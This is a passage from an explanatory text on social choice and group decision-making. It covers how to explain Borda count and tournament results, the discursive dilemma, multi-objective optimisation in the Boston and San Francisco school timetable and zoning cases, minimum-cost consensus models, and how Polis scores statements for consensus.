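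They demonstrate it on the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, using 3,352 ballots and the four main candidates. Kurt Wright had the most first choices. Bob Kiss won under the city's instant run-off system. Andy Montroll would have won a Borda count, and a majority preferred him to each of the others.

The explanation for Montroll combines several imaginary elections. In some, the ballots are so symmetrical that everyone should tie, and in others Montroll should clearly win or share the win. Reinforcement then makes him the winner of the combined election. The last step is to copy every real ballot four times, which gives the real election the same margin between every pair of candidates as the combined one. The two elections should therefore have the same winner.

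This argument is barely longer than one that Peters and colleagues give for eight voters, but to check its last step, a resident would have to compare a table of 24 different rankings with one of 15. For anyone who accepts the Condorcet principle, it justifies the same winner in one line. So the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard an explanation is to follow. Boixel and Endriss add that a longer argument may be more convincing if it rests on simpler principles.

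Peters and colleagues also prove that the recipe can't be much improved without different axioms. If many people vote at random, every explanation from these axioms will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of options. This is because the Borda result depends on the margin between each pair of options, and each symmetrical example accounts for only a limited part of that information. Four options form 6 pairs, 20 form 190 and 200 form 19,900. For plurality voting and approval voting, in which people tick every option they approve of, explanations from the standard axioms must grow at least in proportion to the number of options.

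Explanations of this length are practical for a shortlist of restaurants or prototypes, but Peters and colleagues rule them out for the Pittsburgh food project, which uses a Borda count to choose among hundreds of organisations. Its dispatchers instead see scores and average ranks, which are quick to read but don't show why a Borda count is a good way to combine rankings.

### The votes that were enough

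The method for explaining Borda count results uses hypothetical elections. In *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) use only the real votes and look for the smallest part of them that guarantees the result.

They treat a ballot as a set of judgements about pairs of options. The committee's three ballots contain nine judgements, because each member compares the library with the playground, the library with the garden, and the playground with the garden. An option's Borda score is the number of these comparisons it wins. A *minimal support* for an option is a set of judgements that ensures the option wins whatever the other judgements are, but would not ensure this if any judgement were removed from the set.

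Four judgements are enough for the library to win. Members 1 and 2 both prefer it to the playground and to the garden, which gives it at least 4 points. Each rival takes part in six comparisons and has already lost two, so it can't get more than 4. However the other five judgements went, the library would at least tie for first place, which counts as winning here. The chair could say that the library won because two of the three members preferred it to each alternative, and that the other votes could not have changed this.

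A sceptic can check such an explanation by verifying only four judgements. Larger votes require more. With n voters and m options, the smallest support for a Borda winner contains at least n(m − 1)²/m judgements, or 7,542 out of 20,112 in an election the size of Burlington's. A newspaper could still report them in a few lines as vote totals for each pair of candidates. Contet and colleagues found fast methods to compute the smallest supports for five of the six rules they studied, including the Borda count, and showed how to put the supports into words.

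A minimal support explains why the rule produced the result but doesn't justify the rule. Someone who prefers the veto rule will still think the playground should have won. Contet and colleagues argue that arguments from axioms have the opposite problem. There may be good reasons for several results, so a good reason for the winner doesn't show how the group reached its decision.

Supporters of a losing option may be more interested in why it lost. In August 2026, the same researchers published a method for explaining this in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026). They start from the finding in procedural justice research that explanations matter most when a decision goes against someone. They also cite research showing that publishing all the data, so that anyone can recompute the result, is not enough to create trust.

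Their method searches for the smallest set of judgements that makes an option a *necessary loser*, one that can't win whatever the remaining judgements are. The garden lost four of its six comparisons, so it can have at most 2 of the 9 points. The other two options share at least 7, so one of them has at least 4. The playground came closer to winning, and its supporters need a slightly longer explanation, with five judgements instead of four. It lost twice to the library and once to the garden, so it can have at most 3 points, while the library has at least 4 from its four wins, which include the two over the playground.

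The explanation for the garden doesn't identify the winner, and neither does one of the paper's own examples. That example uses the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats. If one of five candidates has lost three of its four contests, it has at most one win. The ten contests produce two wins per candidate on average, so another candidate must have done better. The proof is correct, but the losing candidate's supporters would probably want to know which candidate did better.

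Contet and colleagues describe exactly when a candidate must lose under each of six voting rules. They give fast methods for finding the smallest explanation under four of the rules and expect that such methods also exist for Borda and Copeland.

The playground's supporters may also want to know how close it came to winning. If either of the members who put the library first had swapped it with the playground, the playground would have won by 4 points to 3. This is a *contrastive explanation*, which identifies a small change that would have altered the result. The 2025 paper notes that finding one is closely related to working out how few votes someone would have to buy to change an election. Here, the explanation shows the playground's supporters that talking to one of those members before the vote might have been enough to change the result.

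### What explanations did for people

An explanation can make people approve of a result more, understand it better or challenge it more effectively. It may do one of these without the others, and experiments have mostly measured approval.

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 180 students from Zurich's two universities. The students first voted on 24 projects in an imaginary city budget. They then saw two lists of winners, labelled A and B. List A came from the greedy rule and list B from Equal Shares, both applied to the votes of 200 simulated residents. The students rated how satisfied they were with each list and how fair and trustworthy they found it. They then received one of three explanations and rated fairness and trust again.

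One group read about 100 words on how each rule works, with a simple graphic. This was a mechanism explanation, and the other two were outcome explanations. The second group saw a graph of how much money had gone to projects that each simulated resident supported, which showed that the greedy rule had left more people with nothing and given some a great deal. The third group saw pie charts comparing each district's and each category's share of the residents with its share of the money.

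The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from −2 (extremely unfair) to 2 (extremely fair).

| Explanation | Equal Shares, before | Equal Shares, after | Greedy rule, before | Greedy rule, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the rules work | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| What individuals got | 0.63 | 0.80 | slightly below 0 | slightly above 0 |
| What districts and categories got | 0.64 | 0.97 | close to 0 | −0.31 |

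Students already thought Equal Shares was fairer before reading any explanation, and each explanation either widened the gap or left it about the same. Explaining how the rules worked helped Equal Shares the most. It also raised that rule's trustworthiness rating from 0.43 to 0.92, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers changed the labels on the trust scale between the two ratings.

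Yet only 49% of the students who read this account said they understood Equal Shares "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 87% for the greedy rule. Equal Shares still gained nearly half a point in fairness, while the greedy rule gained almost nothing, so approval clearly didn't depend on full understanding. The students may have liked the principle of giving each voter an equal part of the budget without following the calculation. That is a sensible reason to approve of a rule, but, like the trust of some Winterthur committee members, it doesn't show that the calculation is correct. Understanding was also self-reported, and some students who felt they understood a rule may have been wrong.

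Explanations don't always make people more satisfied. The pie charts lowered the rating of the greedy rule, and in the Spliddit experiment the table of everyone's points pleased some people and dismayed others. Whoever designs the chart also decides what people will notice. The district charts used a standard on which Equal Shares does well, but a chart of the average share of spending that residents had supported would have favoured the greedy rule.

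The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it could not show how much ratings change when people simply think again. The winners came from simulated votes, so no student had really lost. Even so, students rated the greedy result as fairer if it included more of the projects they had voted for. Yang and colleagues found no such significant link for Equal Shares. This is encouraging for a rule that losers must accept, but the finding should be tested on residents whose own project has just been rejected.

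The city of Aarau used both kinds of explanation in its 2023 budget vote. Before the vote, its website described how Equal Shares works, and afterwards it showed how the money was divided between districts.

In a voting experiment summarised by Contet and colleagues, Suryanarayana and colleagues compared arguments written by online workers with explanations that an algorithm built from features of the votes, such as the candidates' scores. Both were about equally effective at persuading people to accept the winner and see the process as legitimate. This suggests that a group doesn't need a skilled writer to explain each result. However, persuasive arguments can also lead people to accept a bad decision, so acceptance ratings alone don't show whether a decision was good.

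Researchers could separately test whether explanations help people to challenge a result. They could announce the wrong winner to some groups, with a plausible explanation, and count how many people object. Minimal supports should do well here because members can check a few judgements against the ballots. In the dialogue about axioms, a member can instead accept the count but challenge a principle.

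### When a group has no consistent reasons to give

All these methods explain a result in terms of votes and rules, but people often expect a group to give reasons about the matter itself, such as whether a festival is affordable and needed. Majority voting can make it impossible for the group to give such reasons.

Suppose a committee will fund the festival only if its budget is realistic (p) and the neighbourhood needs it (q).

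| | Budget is realistic (p) | Neighbourhood needs it (q) | Both (p and q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, yet most members accept that the budget is realistic, most accept that the neighbourhood needs the festival, and most reject the claim that both are true. This inconsistency between majority votes is called the *discursive dilemma*. If the committee turns the festival down, the organisers can point out that it accepted both of the conditions it had set. If it funds the festival, it goes against the two of its three members who voted that the conditions were not both met.

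The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the majority threshold doesn't solve the problem. They showed that no procedure can meet four requirements together if the questions include p, q and "p and q". The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual judgements. It must treat all members alike. It must treat all propositions alike, so that the group's verdict on each one depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. And the group's verdicts must be consistent and leave no question open.

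The example shows why, at least for three members. If a procedure treats all members alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters can determine whether the group accepts a proposition. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept that "p and q" is false. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which can't all be true. If two are not enough, the group accepts none of them. Since it can't leave a question open, it must then hold that p is false and that "p and q" is true, which is also contradictory.

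A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) studies several procedures that do this. The *premise-based procedure* gives up treating all propositions alike. The committee votes only on p and q and deduces the rest, so it funds the festival and has consistent reasons for doing so. If the committee instead voted only on the conclusion, it would reject the festival but have no collective view on the budget or the need.

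A *quota rule* requires more support than a simple majority. If the committee accepts only what all three members agree on, it will never contradict itself, but in this case it will not reach any verdicts. A *distance-based procedure* selects the consistent set of verdicts that requires the fewest changes to the members' judgements. Here it produces a tie, because adopting any one member's views would require four changes, and the committee would need another way to choose. The committee could also let one member decide, which would be consistent but would not treat the members equally.

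Whether the festival gets its money depends on whether the committee votes on the premises or on the conclusion, so the committee should choose between them before anyone knows how members will vote. Endriss and colleagues also examine how hard it is to determine in advance whether a set of questions could produce an inconsistent result under a given procedure.

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) uses one kind of "and" for a single majority that supports both conditions p and q, and another for two separate majorities that each support one of them. A group can then state, without contradiction, that each condition had a majority but that no majority accepted both. It can also adopt a rule that two separate majorities are enough. The group can therefore explain its decision honestly, though its members still have to agree on the rule.

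The remaining requirement is that the procedure must work for any combination of judgements. If discussion makes the troublesome combinations rarer, a group may not need to give up any of the other requirements. The best evidence for this comes from a related problem, in which members rank the options. Suppose three members rank the library, the playground and the garden as follows.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
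| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | library | playground | garden |
| Second | playground | garden | library |
| Third | garden | library | playground |

Two members prefer the library to the playground, two prefer the playground to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the library. This is a *voting cycle*, one of the 12 cases in which Boixel and Endriss could justify only a three-way tie.

A cycle can't occur if the rankings are *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. With three options, this is possible whenever there is one that nobody ranks last, which then goes in the middle.

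Suppose the members discuss costs and come to see the library as the middle option between a cheap garden and an expensive playground. Member 2 still likes the playground best but now puts the library second. The library then beats each of the others by 2 to 1. Agreeing that the choice is about cost is enough to produce a winner, even though all three members keep their original favourites.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens receives balanced information and discusses an issue in moderated groups. After the discussions, the participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked than before. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so the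 change was not just a by-product of growing agreement. However, the organisers of a deliberative poll choose the briefing materials, which may suggest a particular way of arranging the options.

These findings concern rankings and don't show how often discussion resolves a conflict between reasons and conclusions. In the festival example, the majority's views would become consistent if any one member changed their mind about either the budget or the need. Of the six possible changes, two would lead the committee to fund the festival (persuading member 2 of the need or member 3 of the budget), and the other four would lead it to refuse.

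## Optimisers that search for a trade-off or a compromise

Some group decisions have too many options for people to list and vote on. A school district that can give each of ten schools one of three start times has 59,049 possible timetables, so it needs an optimiser to find the few worth discussing. People have to specify what makes a timetable good, and they usually have several conflicting goals.

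### Why several goals rarely have one best answer

Suppose a district wants cheap buses and little disruption, and only four timetables are workable.

| Timetable | Yearly bus cost | Pupils whose start time changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | $10 million | 0 |
| Q | $7 million | 6,000 |
| R | $8 million | 7,000 |
| S | $4 million | 10,000 |

Choosing R would be a mistake, because Q costs less and disrupts fewer pupils. P, Q and S make up the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option beats on one goal without doing worse on another. The figures can't determine which of these three to choose.

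A *weighted sum* puts all the goals on one scale and chooses the option with the lowest total. If changing the start time of 1,000 pupils counts as much as spending $1 million, P scores 10, Q scores 13 and S scores 14, so P wins. If it counts as much as spending $500,000, S wins with 9. The winner changes at $600,000, where P and S tie at 10 and Q scores 10.6. No weight selects Q, although it is the only middle option. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) adds that weights mean little to the people who have to set them, and that a weighted sum assumes a gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on another.

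The district could instead set a *constraint*, such as a limit of 7,000 pupils, and ask for the cheapest timetable within it, which is Q. A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, but people who set one without seeing the options can end up paying much more. For example, a limit of 5,000 sounds only slightly stricter but leaves only P, which costs $3 million more than Q.

### Setting targets and finding out what blocks them

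Interactive methods let people see some results before they commit. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes one, the reference point method, which Wierzbicki proposed in 1982. For the district, it would work as follows.

1. The group names a target for each goal, say $6 million and 4,000 pupils. No timetable meets both.
2. The optimiser looks for the option on the front that comes closest, for example by making the largest shortfall as small as possible. If $1 million counts the same as 1,000 pupils, P misses its worst target by 4, Q by 2 and S by 6. The group sees Q.
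3. The group accepts Q or changes the targets. If it now asks for $4 million and 8,000 pupils, P misses by 6, Q by 3 and S by 2, so the group sees S.

The method can find Q, which the weighted sum could not. It still relies partly on weights, since somebody has to decide how many pupils count the same as $1 million. But the group can correct a poor choice by moving the targets, without having to specify a weight.

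Sometimes a group insists on limits that no option can meet. If the district demands a cost of at most $5 million, at most 7,000 changes and no high school starting before 8:30, the program will find no solution. A useful explanation identifies the smallest set of conflicting demands, much as Boixel and Endriss's solver does for axioms. Here the limits on cost and changes together rule out every option, so dropping the rule on high schools would not help. The program can then suggest either spending $7 million or accepting 10,000 changes.

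Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, list several such conversational tools, including a 2023 chatbot that diagnoses why a problem has no solution and OptiGuide, which answers what-if questions. Newer work explains what the optimiser has learned about its user. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims to learn the user's preferences in a form people can interpret, because critical decisions have to be understood, trusted and justified. It notes that only a few explainable or interpretable methods of its kind exist.

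### The Boston timetable

In 2016 Boston spent $120 million on busing nearly 30,000 pupils to about 230 schools. The district staggered school start times so that each bus could make several trips, and had not restructured this schedule since 1990. Many high schools started before 8 a.m., and wealthier and whiter schools tended to have better start times.

Dimitris Bertsimas and his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won a contest that the district held in 2017. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the district adopted the team's bus plan, which eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

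Start times affected far more people. Officials wanted more high school pupils to start after 8 a.m. and fewer young children to leave after 4 p.m. They also wanted to protect pupils with special needs, cut costs and distribute good times more fairly. They ranked these goals above "minimizing overall change in the system", as Goodman reports in an earlier essay for The Regulatory Review.

The program took about 30 minutes to produce a timetable that did well on the chosen goals. About 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Previously, this was the most common slot only for white pupils, and only 39% of them had it. The new timetable would save the district up to $15 million a year and change the start times of 84% of schools.

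Families saw the new start times in December 2017, nine months before they were due to take effect. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents with children at different schools faced up to three bus schedules, and others worried about lost sleep, teenagers' jobs and their own working hours. WGBH (2017) quoted a parent of five who could not afford after-school care. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, but parents at one such school, the Henderson, told WBUR (2017) that it would open much earlier. More than 8,000 people signed a petition.

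Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he defended the goals but conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### Who or what failed in Boston

The MIT team thought families who stood to lose had drowned out a plan that helped most people. They showed Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters in it were white, while about 15% of families in the school system were white. Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively".

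Privilege can't be the whole explanation, because two civil rights organisations also opposed the timetable. According to Goodman, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice argued that poorer households had less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The change could therefore burden them more, even though the timetable shared good start times equally.

Ito had co-signed a newspaper article that blamed city officials for the goals they gave the algorithm. After meeting the team, he partly changed his mind. He argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that people would have accepted the timetable as better overall if they had understood what it was optimising. Goodman is less sure, and thinks the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however well officials explained it. Nobody tested either view before the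 timetable was withdrawn.

Goodman mainly criticises the consultation. The district reached about 10,000 people and held 17 community meetings, but it asked people about their values in the abstract. They had almost no chance to try the model, see how pursuing one goal affected the others, or ask for a different balance. The contest had not required tools for doing so, or any way to appeal. After the plan had been abandoned, the *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers trade off cost, parents' preferences and pupils' health.

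The objective was also flawed, because an average can improve while one six-year-old's school day starts more than two hours earlier. Ito notes that the team could have added constraints against extreme cases, such as a school day that ended at 1:30 p.m. These might have made the timetable more expensive or less fair, and residents could have debated how much money or fairness to give up. Instead they had to choose between the computed timetable and the old one.

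The old timetable also disadvantaged some schools and families. Boston's teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but called it difficult news for schools that finished after 4:10 p.m. and for families who had looked forward to later high school starts. People who would have gained from the change had less reason to protest at City Hall than those who would have lost out.

### San Francisco's school lottery

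San Francisco had trouble with a school-matching algorithm even though it gave many families what they had asked for. From 2011, families could rank any of the city's elementary schools. The algorithm assigned places using these rankings, the number of seats and a set of priorities, first for siblings and then for children from areas with the lowest test scores. It used a variant of *top trading cycles*. In the basic version, each child points to their favourite school with space left, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. If Mia has the highest priority at one school and Leo at another, and each wants the other's school, the pointers form a loop and the two trade places. The algorithm then removes them and repeats the process with the remaining children.

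In such a system, nobody can get a better place by lying about their preferences. The city hoped the system would also reduce segregation, but by 2018 segregation had increased, and the Board of Education voted to replace it. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, looked for the reasons using 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017, 13 interviews with parents and a set of online discussions.

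The algorithm served disadvantaged areas very well by its own objective. Among children with priority because of where they lived, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But the priority children enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% in the other children's schools. The average for schools near the priority children's homes was lower still, at 31.6%. Families can only choose from the schools they know about and can reach. One parent without a car had to turn down a school at the top of a hill because her child, who had special needs, could not have walked there in the rain.

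Families with this priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. They may have ranked fewer because they were confident, since nearly all of them got their first choice, or because they lacked time for school visits, which one parent compared to a full-time job. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many thought it was mostly random, though it used chance only to break ties. They also exchanged contradictory tips for beating it. The proof that ranking schools in true order of preference is the best strategy did little to help people who had never heard of it or didn't believe it.

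The city had wanted integrated schools, but the algorithm was designed to satisfy families' preferences. Those preferences were already divided by race and income, so the resulting schools were too. Robertson and colleagues suggest asking families how much factors such as distance and language programmes matter to them, and making it easier to appeal. Their interviews mostly reached well-educated parents, so they provide little evidence about why poorer families chose as they did.

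### Choosing among thousands of good timetables

In December 2020, the same district asked Delarue for help with its start times. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. San Francisco's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Pupils were learning online because of the pandemic, so the district could introduce a new timetable when the buildings reopened.

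Delarue, Lian and Martin, in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describe a different way of working from Boston's. It needed both the researchers' knowledge of the algorithms and the officials' knowledge of the schools. In Boston, each new timetable had taken half an hour to compute. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the team switched to a simpler estimate of bus costs that took tens of seconds. They used it to generate a few thousand timetables that kept costs down, and put them into a spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about and saw the best remaining timetables, without going back to the researchers each time.

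By April 2021 they had chosen start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 for the city's 133 schools. The timetable saved nearly $5.5 million a year. It also let many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so their teachers could train together, the kind of benefit an outside researcher could easily miss.

In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, a majority approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses from Georgia Tech, found more mixed results, with satisfaction averaging 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. An interactive search can find a timetable that suits more people, but it can't give everyone their first choice of start time. Satisfaction averaged 4.09 among parents who got their first choice, 2.73 among those who got their second and 1.84 among those who got their third. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families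 2.98.

San Francisco may have avoided a revolt like Boston's for reasons other than interaction. It had a legal deadline, its school buildings were closed, and families may have had bigger worries during the pandemic. It is also unclear how many families took part. Drossman and colleagues say that parents and principals explored the options too, but most accounts describe a tool for policymakers. The district's page, SFUSD (2022), announced a spring 2022 survey on which of the three start times families preferred, months after the change. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that officials can find a workable compromise faster if they can explore the options themselves.

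Drossman and colleagues have since tested whether a chatbot could replace the spreadsheet. They simplified the problem to ten schools and had language models play the stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. Across nearly 3,500 conversations with chatbots that could run an optimiser, the simulated stakeholders got their best possible timetable 65% of the time after a full conversation and 17% of the time after a single exchange. Single exchanges did badly even when the stakeholders tried to state everything they wanted at the start.

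Chatbots with purpose-built tools did better than general ones, which sometimes made modelling errors without warning. The gap was smaller with GPT-5 than with GPT-3.5, so current models may need these tools less. However, each chatbot served only one stakeholder at a time, and the simulated parents followed fixed formulas, so hearing about another family's problem couldn't change their preferences.

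### Drawing school zones together

San Francisco also used interactive optimisation to replace its school lottery. In 2020 the Board approved a system in which families would choose among the schools in their own zone, but it postponed drawing the boundaries. That step involved the hardest choices, because large zones can mix neighbourhoods but small ones keep children close to home.

Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe in *Optimization Meets Participation* how they and district staff searched for boundaries in a project presented in 2025. Staff found it easier to set limits than weights, and easier to react to a map than to an abstract goal.

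1. Focus groups with district staff, city agencies and parent leaders helped to choose what to measure, such as the shortage of seats in each zone and how far each zone's share of low-income pupils was from the city average.
2. Participants started with limits that at least one map could meet, then tightened them step by step until no map could. The last map that worked was roughly on the Pareto front, so they kept it.
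3. They discussed which limit to loosen and searched again in another direction.
4. They compared the maps they had kept on a screen that also showed things the limits left out, such as access to public transport.

The second step shows people which goals block each other, because the search fails as soon as they ask for too much. The researchers also built a prototype in which a language model turned plain-language requests into constraints, so people could explore without a researcher present.

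The process produced 242 maps, which staff cut to 25. One staff member first removed maps with impractical shapes or with zones divided by highways, parks or hills, which the program had not accounted for. Staff then dropped any map outside the top quarter overall or in the bottom half on diversity, proximity or predictability. In simulations, only maps with six large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them. Maps with 18 small zones tended to do better on distance but didn't reduce segregation. These results reflect the preferences of district staff. Jeloudar and colleagues say that standard aggregation rules could combine staff preferences with those of other groups, but the researchers had not yet done this.

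A district can sometimes improve on several goals without giving anything up. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Gillani, 2025) found plans that improved socioeconomic integration, transport and the continuity between elementary, middle and high schools all at once. This is possible when the existing boundaries, like timetable R, are worse than another option on every count. Local officials still struggled to build the political will for change.

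San Francisco never put its zones into practice. On 13 October 2026 the Board voted 5–2 for a neighbourhood system, which had less support from parents than an alternative that kept more choice (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). From autumn 2028, the city will guarantee each elementary school child a neighbourhood school (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*). Many families who disliked the lottery also doubt that its replacement will work.

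Lo and colleagues began studying the zones in 2019 and published their study three weeks after the vote. In *School choice in San Francisco*, Roth (2026) presents it alongside the district's announcement. Lo and colleagues conclude that no policy beats another on every goal, so the study can't show that the Board chose wrongly. A neighbourhood system is predictable and keeps children close to home. But about three-quarters of the children with priority in 2017 had used the old system to enrol outside the areas with the lowest scores, and children like them may lose the most.

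### The cheapest way to agree

School optimisers change the plan to suit people's preferences. *Minimum-cost consensus models* do the opposite and calculate how far people's opinions would have to move for a group to agree. Each member i starts with an opinion oᵢ, expressed as a number. The program looks for adjusted opinions xᵢ and a common value m that

minimise Σ cᵢ|oᵢ − xᵢ|, with |xᵢ − m| ≤ ε for every member

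Here cᵢ is the cost of moving member i by one unit, which could stand for compensation or the time it takes to persuade them. The tolerance ε is the furthest any member may end up from the common value.

Suppose three members want to spend $2,000, $5,000 and $9,000 on a festival, and agreement means being within $1,000 of a common figure. In thousands of dollars, the opinions are 2, 5 and 9, and ε is 1.

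| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Common value | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original opinions | 2 | 5 | 9 | | |
| Each unit costs 1 for everyone | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Each unit costs 3 for member 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

With equal costs, the total movement is 5, because members 1 and 3 start 7 apart and can end at most 2 apart. Any common value from 4 to 6 achieves this total, so the model doesn't determine who gives up more. Member 1 could move by anywhere from 1 to 3.

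If member 3's cost per unit triples, the first solution has a total cost of 11, because moving her from 9 to 6 now costs 9. Moving the others to 7 and leaving her at 9 has a lower total cost. She can stay put whenever her cost per unit is above 2, because moving both of the others costs only 2 per unit. A member therefore benefits from being stubborn or from pretending to be.

A program can't change anyone's opinion, so it would have to present its suggestions in rounds. In *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023), a mediator makes a proposal, members update their opinions in response, and the mediator makes a new proposal. Each proposal is a Fréchet barycentre, a kind of weighted average that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to everyone's opinion. The method is intended for climate negotiations, where nobody can force a country to agree.

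For the festival, the equally weighted average is 5.33. If everyone moves halfway towards it in each round, their opinions after two rounds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6.25, which is close enough to stop. But if member 3 refuses to move, each new average is higher than the last. After six rounds the other two are just above 7, and she is still at 9. She gains about as much from these rounds as she did from the cost formula.

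The obvious defence is to ignore claims about cost and count everyone's movement equally. If the group also settles ties by taking the common value closest to the middle opinion, the result is 5, and member 3 gains nothing by exaggerating her opinion to 11. However, member 3 then moves by 3 and member 1 by only 2. The group could even this out by minimising the largest movement. Members 1 and 3 would each move by 2.5 and the common value would be 5.5, but member 3 could raise it to 6.5 by claiming to want 11. A facilitator could also give less weight to members who refuse to move, which would discourage bluffing but penalise anyone with a good reason for holding out.

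The model does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Member 3 may want $9,000 because she has seen a quote for the stage that the others haven't. Whether they should move towards her or she towards them depends on whether she is right about the quote. The calculation is the same either way, because a high cost of changing a member's position can come from evidence, principle or bad temper. By Habermas's standard, agreement has to come from argument, so a member who accepts a suggested 7 to end the meeting does not meet it.

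Splitting the difference is reasonable when members want to spend different amounts and their disagreement doesn't come from a fact that only some of them know. A chair can also use the calculation to see how far apart the group is and decide whose reasons to ask for first. The calculation is more dangerous when someone estimates the burden on each person from how loudly they object. A school district that did this would change the timetables of families who hadn't protested and spare those who had.

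## Opinion maps that guide discussion and show losers why they lost

A consensus model can calculate how far each member would have to move, but it doesn't show who shares a member's view or what the other side might accept. An *opinion map* does this by plotting each person as a dot and placing people who vote alike close together. Organisers have used such maps to look for common ground in large crowds, form discussion groups, choose topics for debate at meetings, and show people who lost a vote what the others think.

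### How Polis draws its map

The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, an open-source program from 2012. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme, in which citizens and officials discuss new laws, used it to consider how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Polis*.

1. The organiser asks a question and writes some opening statements. Participants can add short statements of their own, which a moderator can accept or reject.
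2. The software shows each participant one statement at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to it.
3. The votes go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a person hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
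4. *Principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the directions in which the rows differ most, reduces the table to two dimensions. A person who started with a hundred coordinates, one per statement, now has two and becomes a dot on the map.
5. A *clustering* program sorts the dots into groups so that people lie as close as possible to the centre of their own group. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people best. A new number has to win four times in a row before the display changes.
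6. The software lists the statements that most distinguish each group from the rest, and scores every statement for agreement across groups.

The score in the last step is called *group-informed consensus*. If A is the number of people in a group who agree with a statement, and N is the number in that group who voted on it, the score is

C = product over all groups of (A + 1) / (N + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral value of one half. Suppose 100 residents discuss a shopping street, and the software finds a group of 70 who want fewer cars and a group of 30, most of whom run shops.

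| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban cars all week | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0.03 |
| Ban cars on Sundays | 42 | 18 | 60 | 0.35 |
| Guarantee access for deliveries | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.42 |

The weekly ban has the most supporters but by far the lowest score. This is deliberate, according to *Group Informed Consensus* by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. Even one small group can keep a statement off the top of the list if its members are united against it, which protects minorities from being outvoted on everything.

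The other two rows are harder to defend. They use the proportions of an example in *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). A majority of each group supports the Sunday ban, while most of the larger group doesn't support guaranteed deliveries, yet deliveries score higher. This is because multiplying the groups' approval rates ranks statements by how many pairs of supporters they have from opposite groups. Deliveries have 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs and the Sunday ban has 42 × 18 = 756. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its approval in the least favourable group, so it would put the Sunday ban first with 60% against 43%. Whoever chooses the platform is therefore choosing between two reasonable readings of "common ground".

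A statement can also score highly without being useful. For example, nearly all 100 residents would probably agree that the street should be pleasant. The 2026 paper *Probably Approximately Consensus* argues that a search for consensus should give weight to how much an issue matters in the discussion, because the most widely approved statements may be less relevant.

### What the map leaves out

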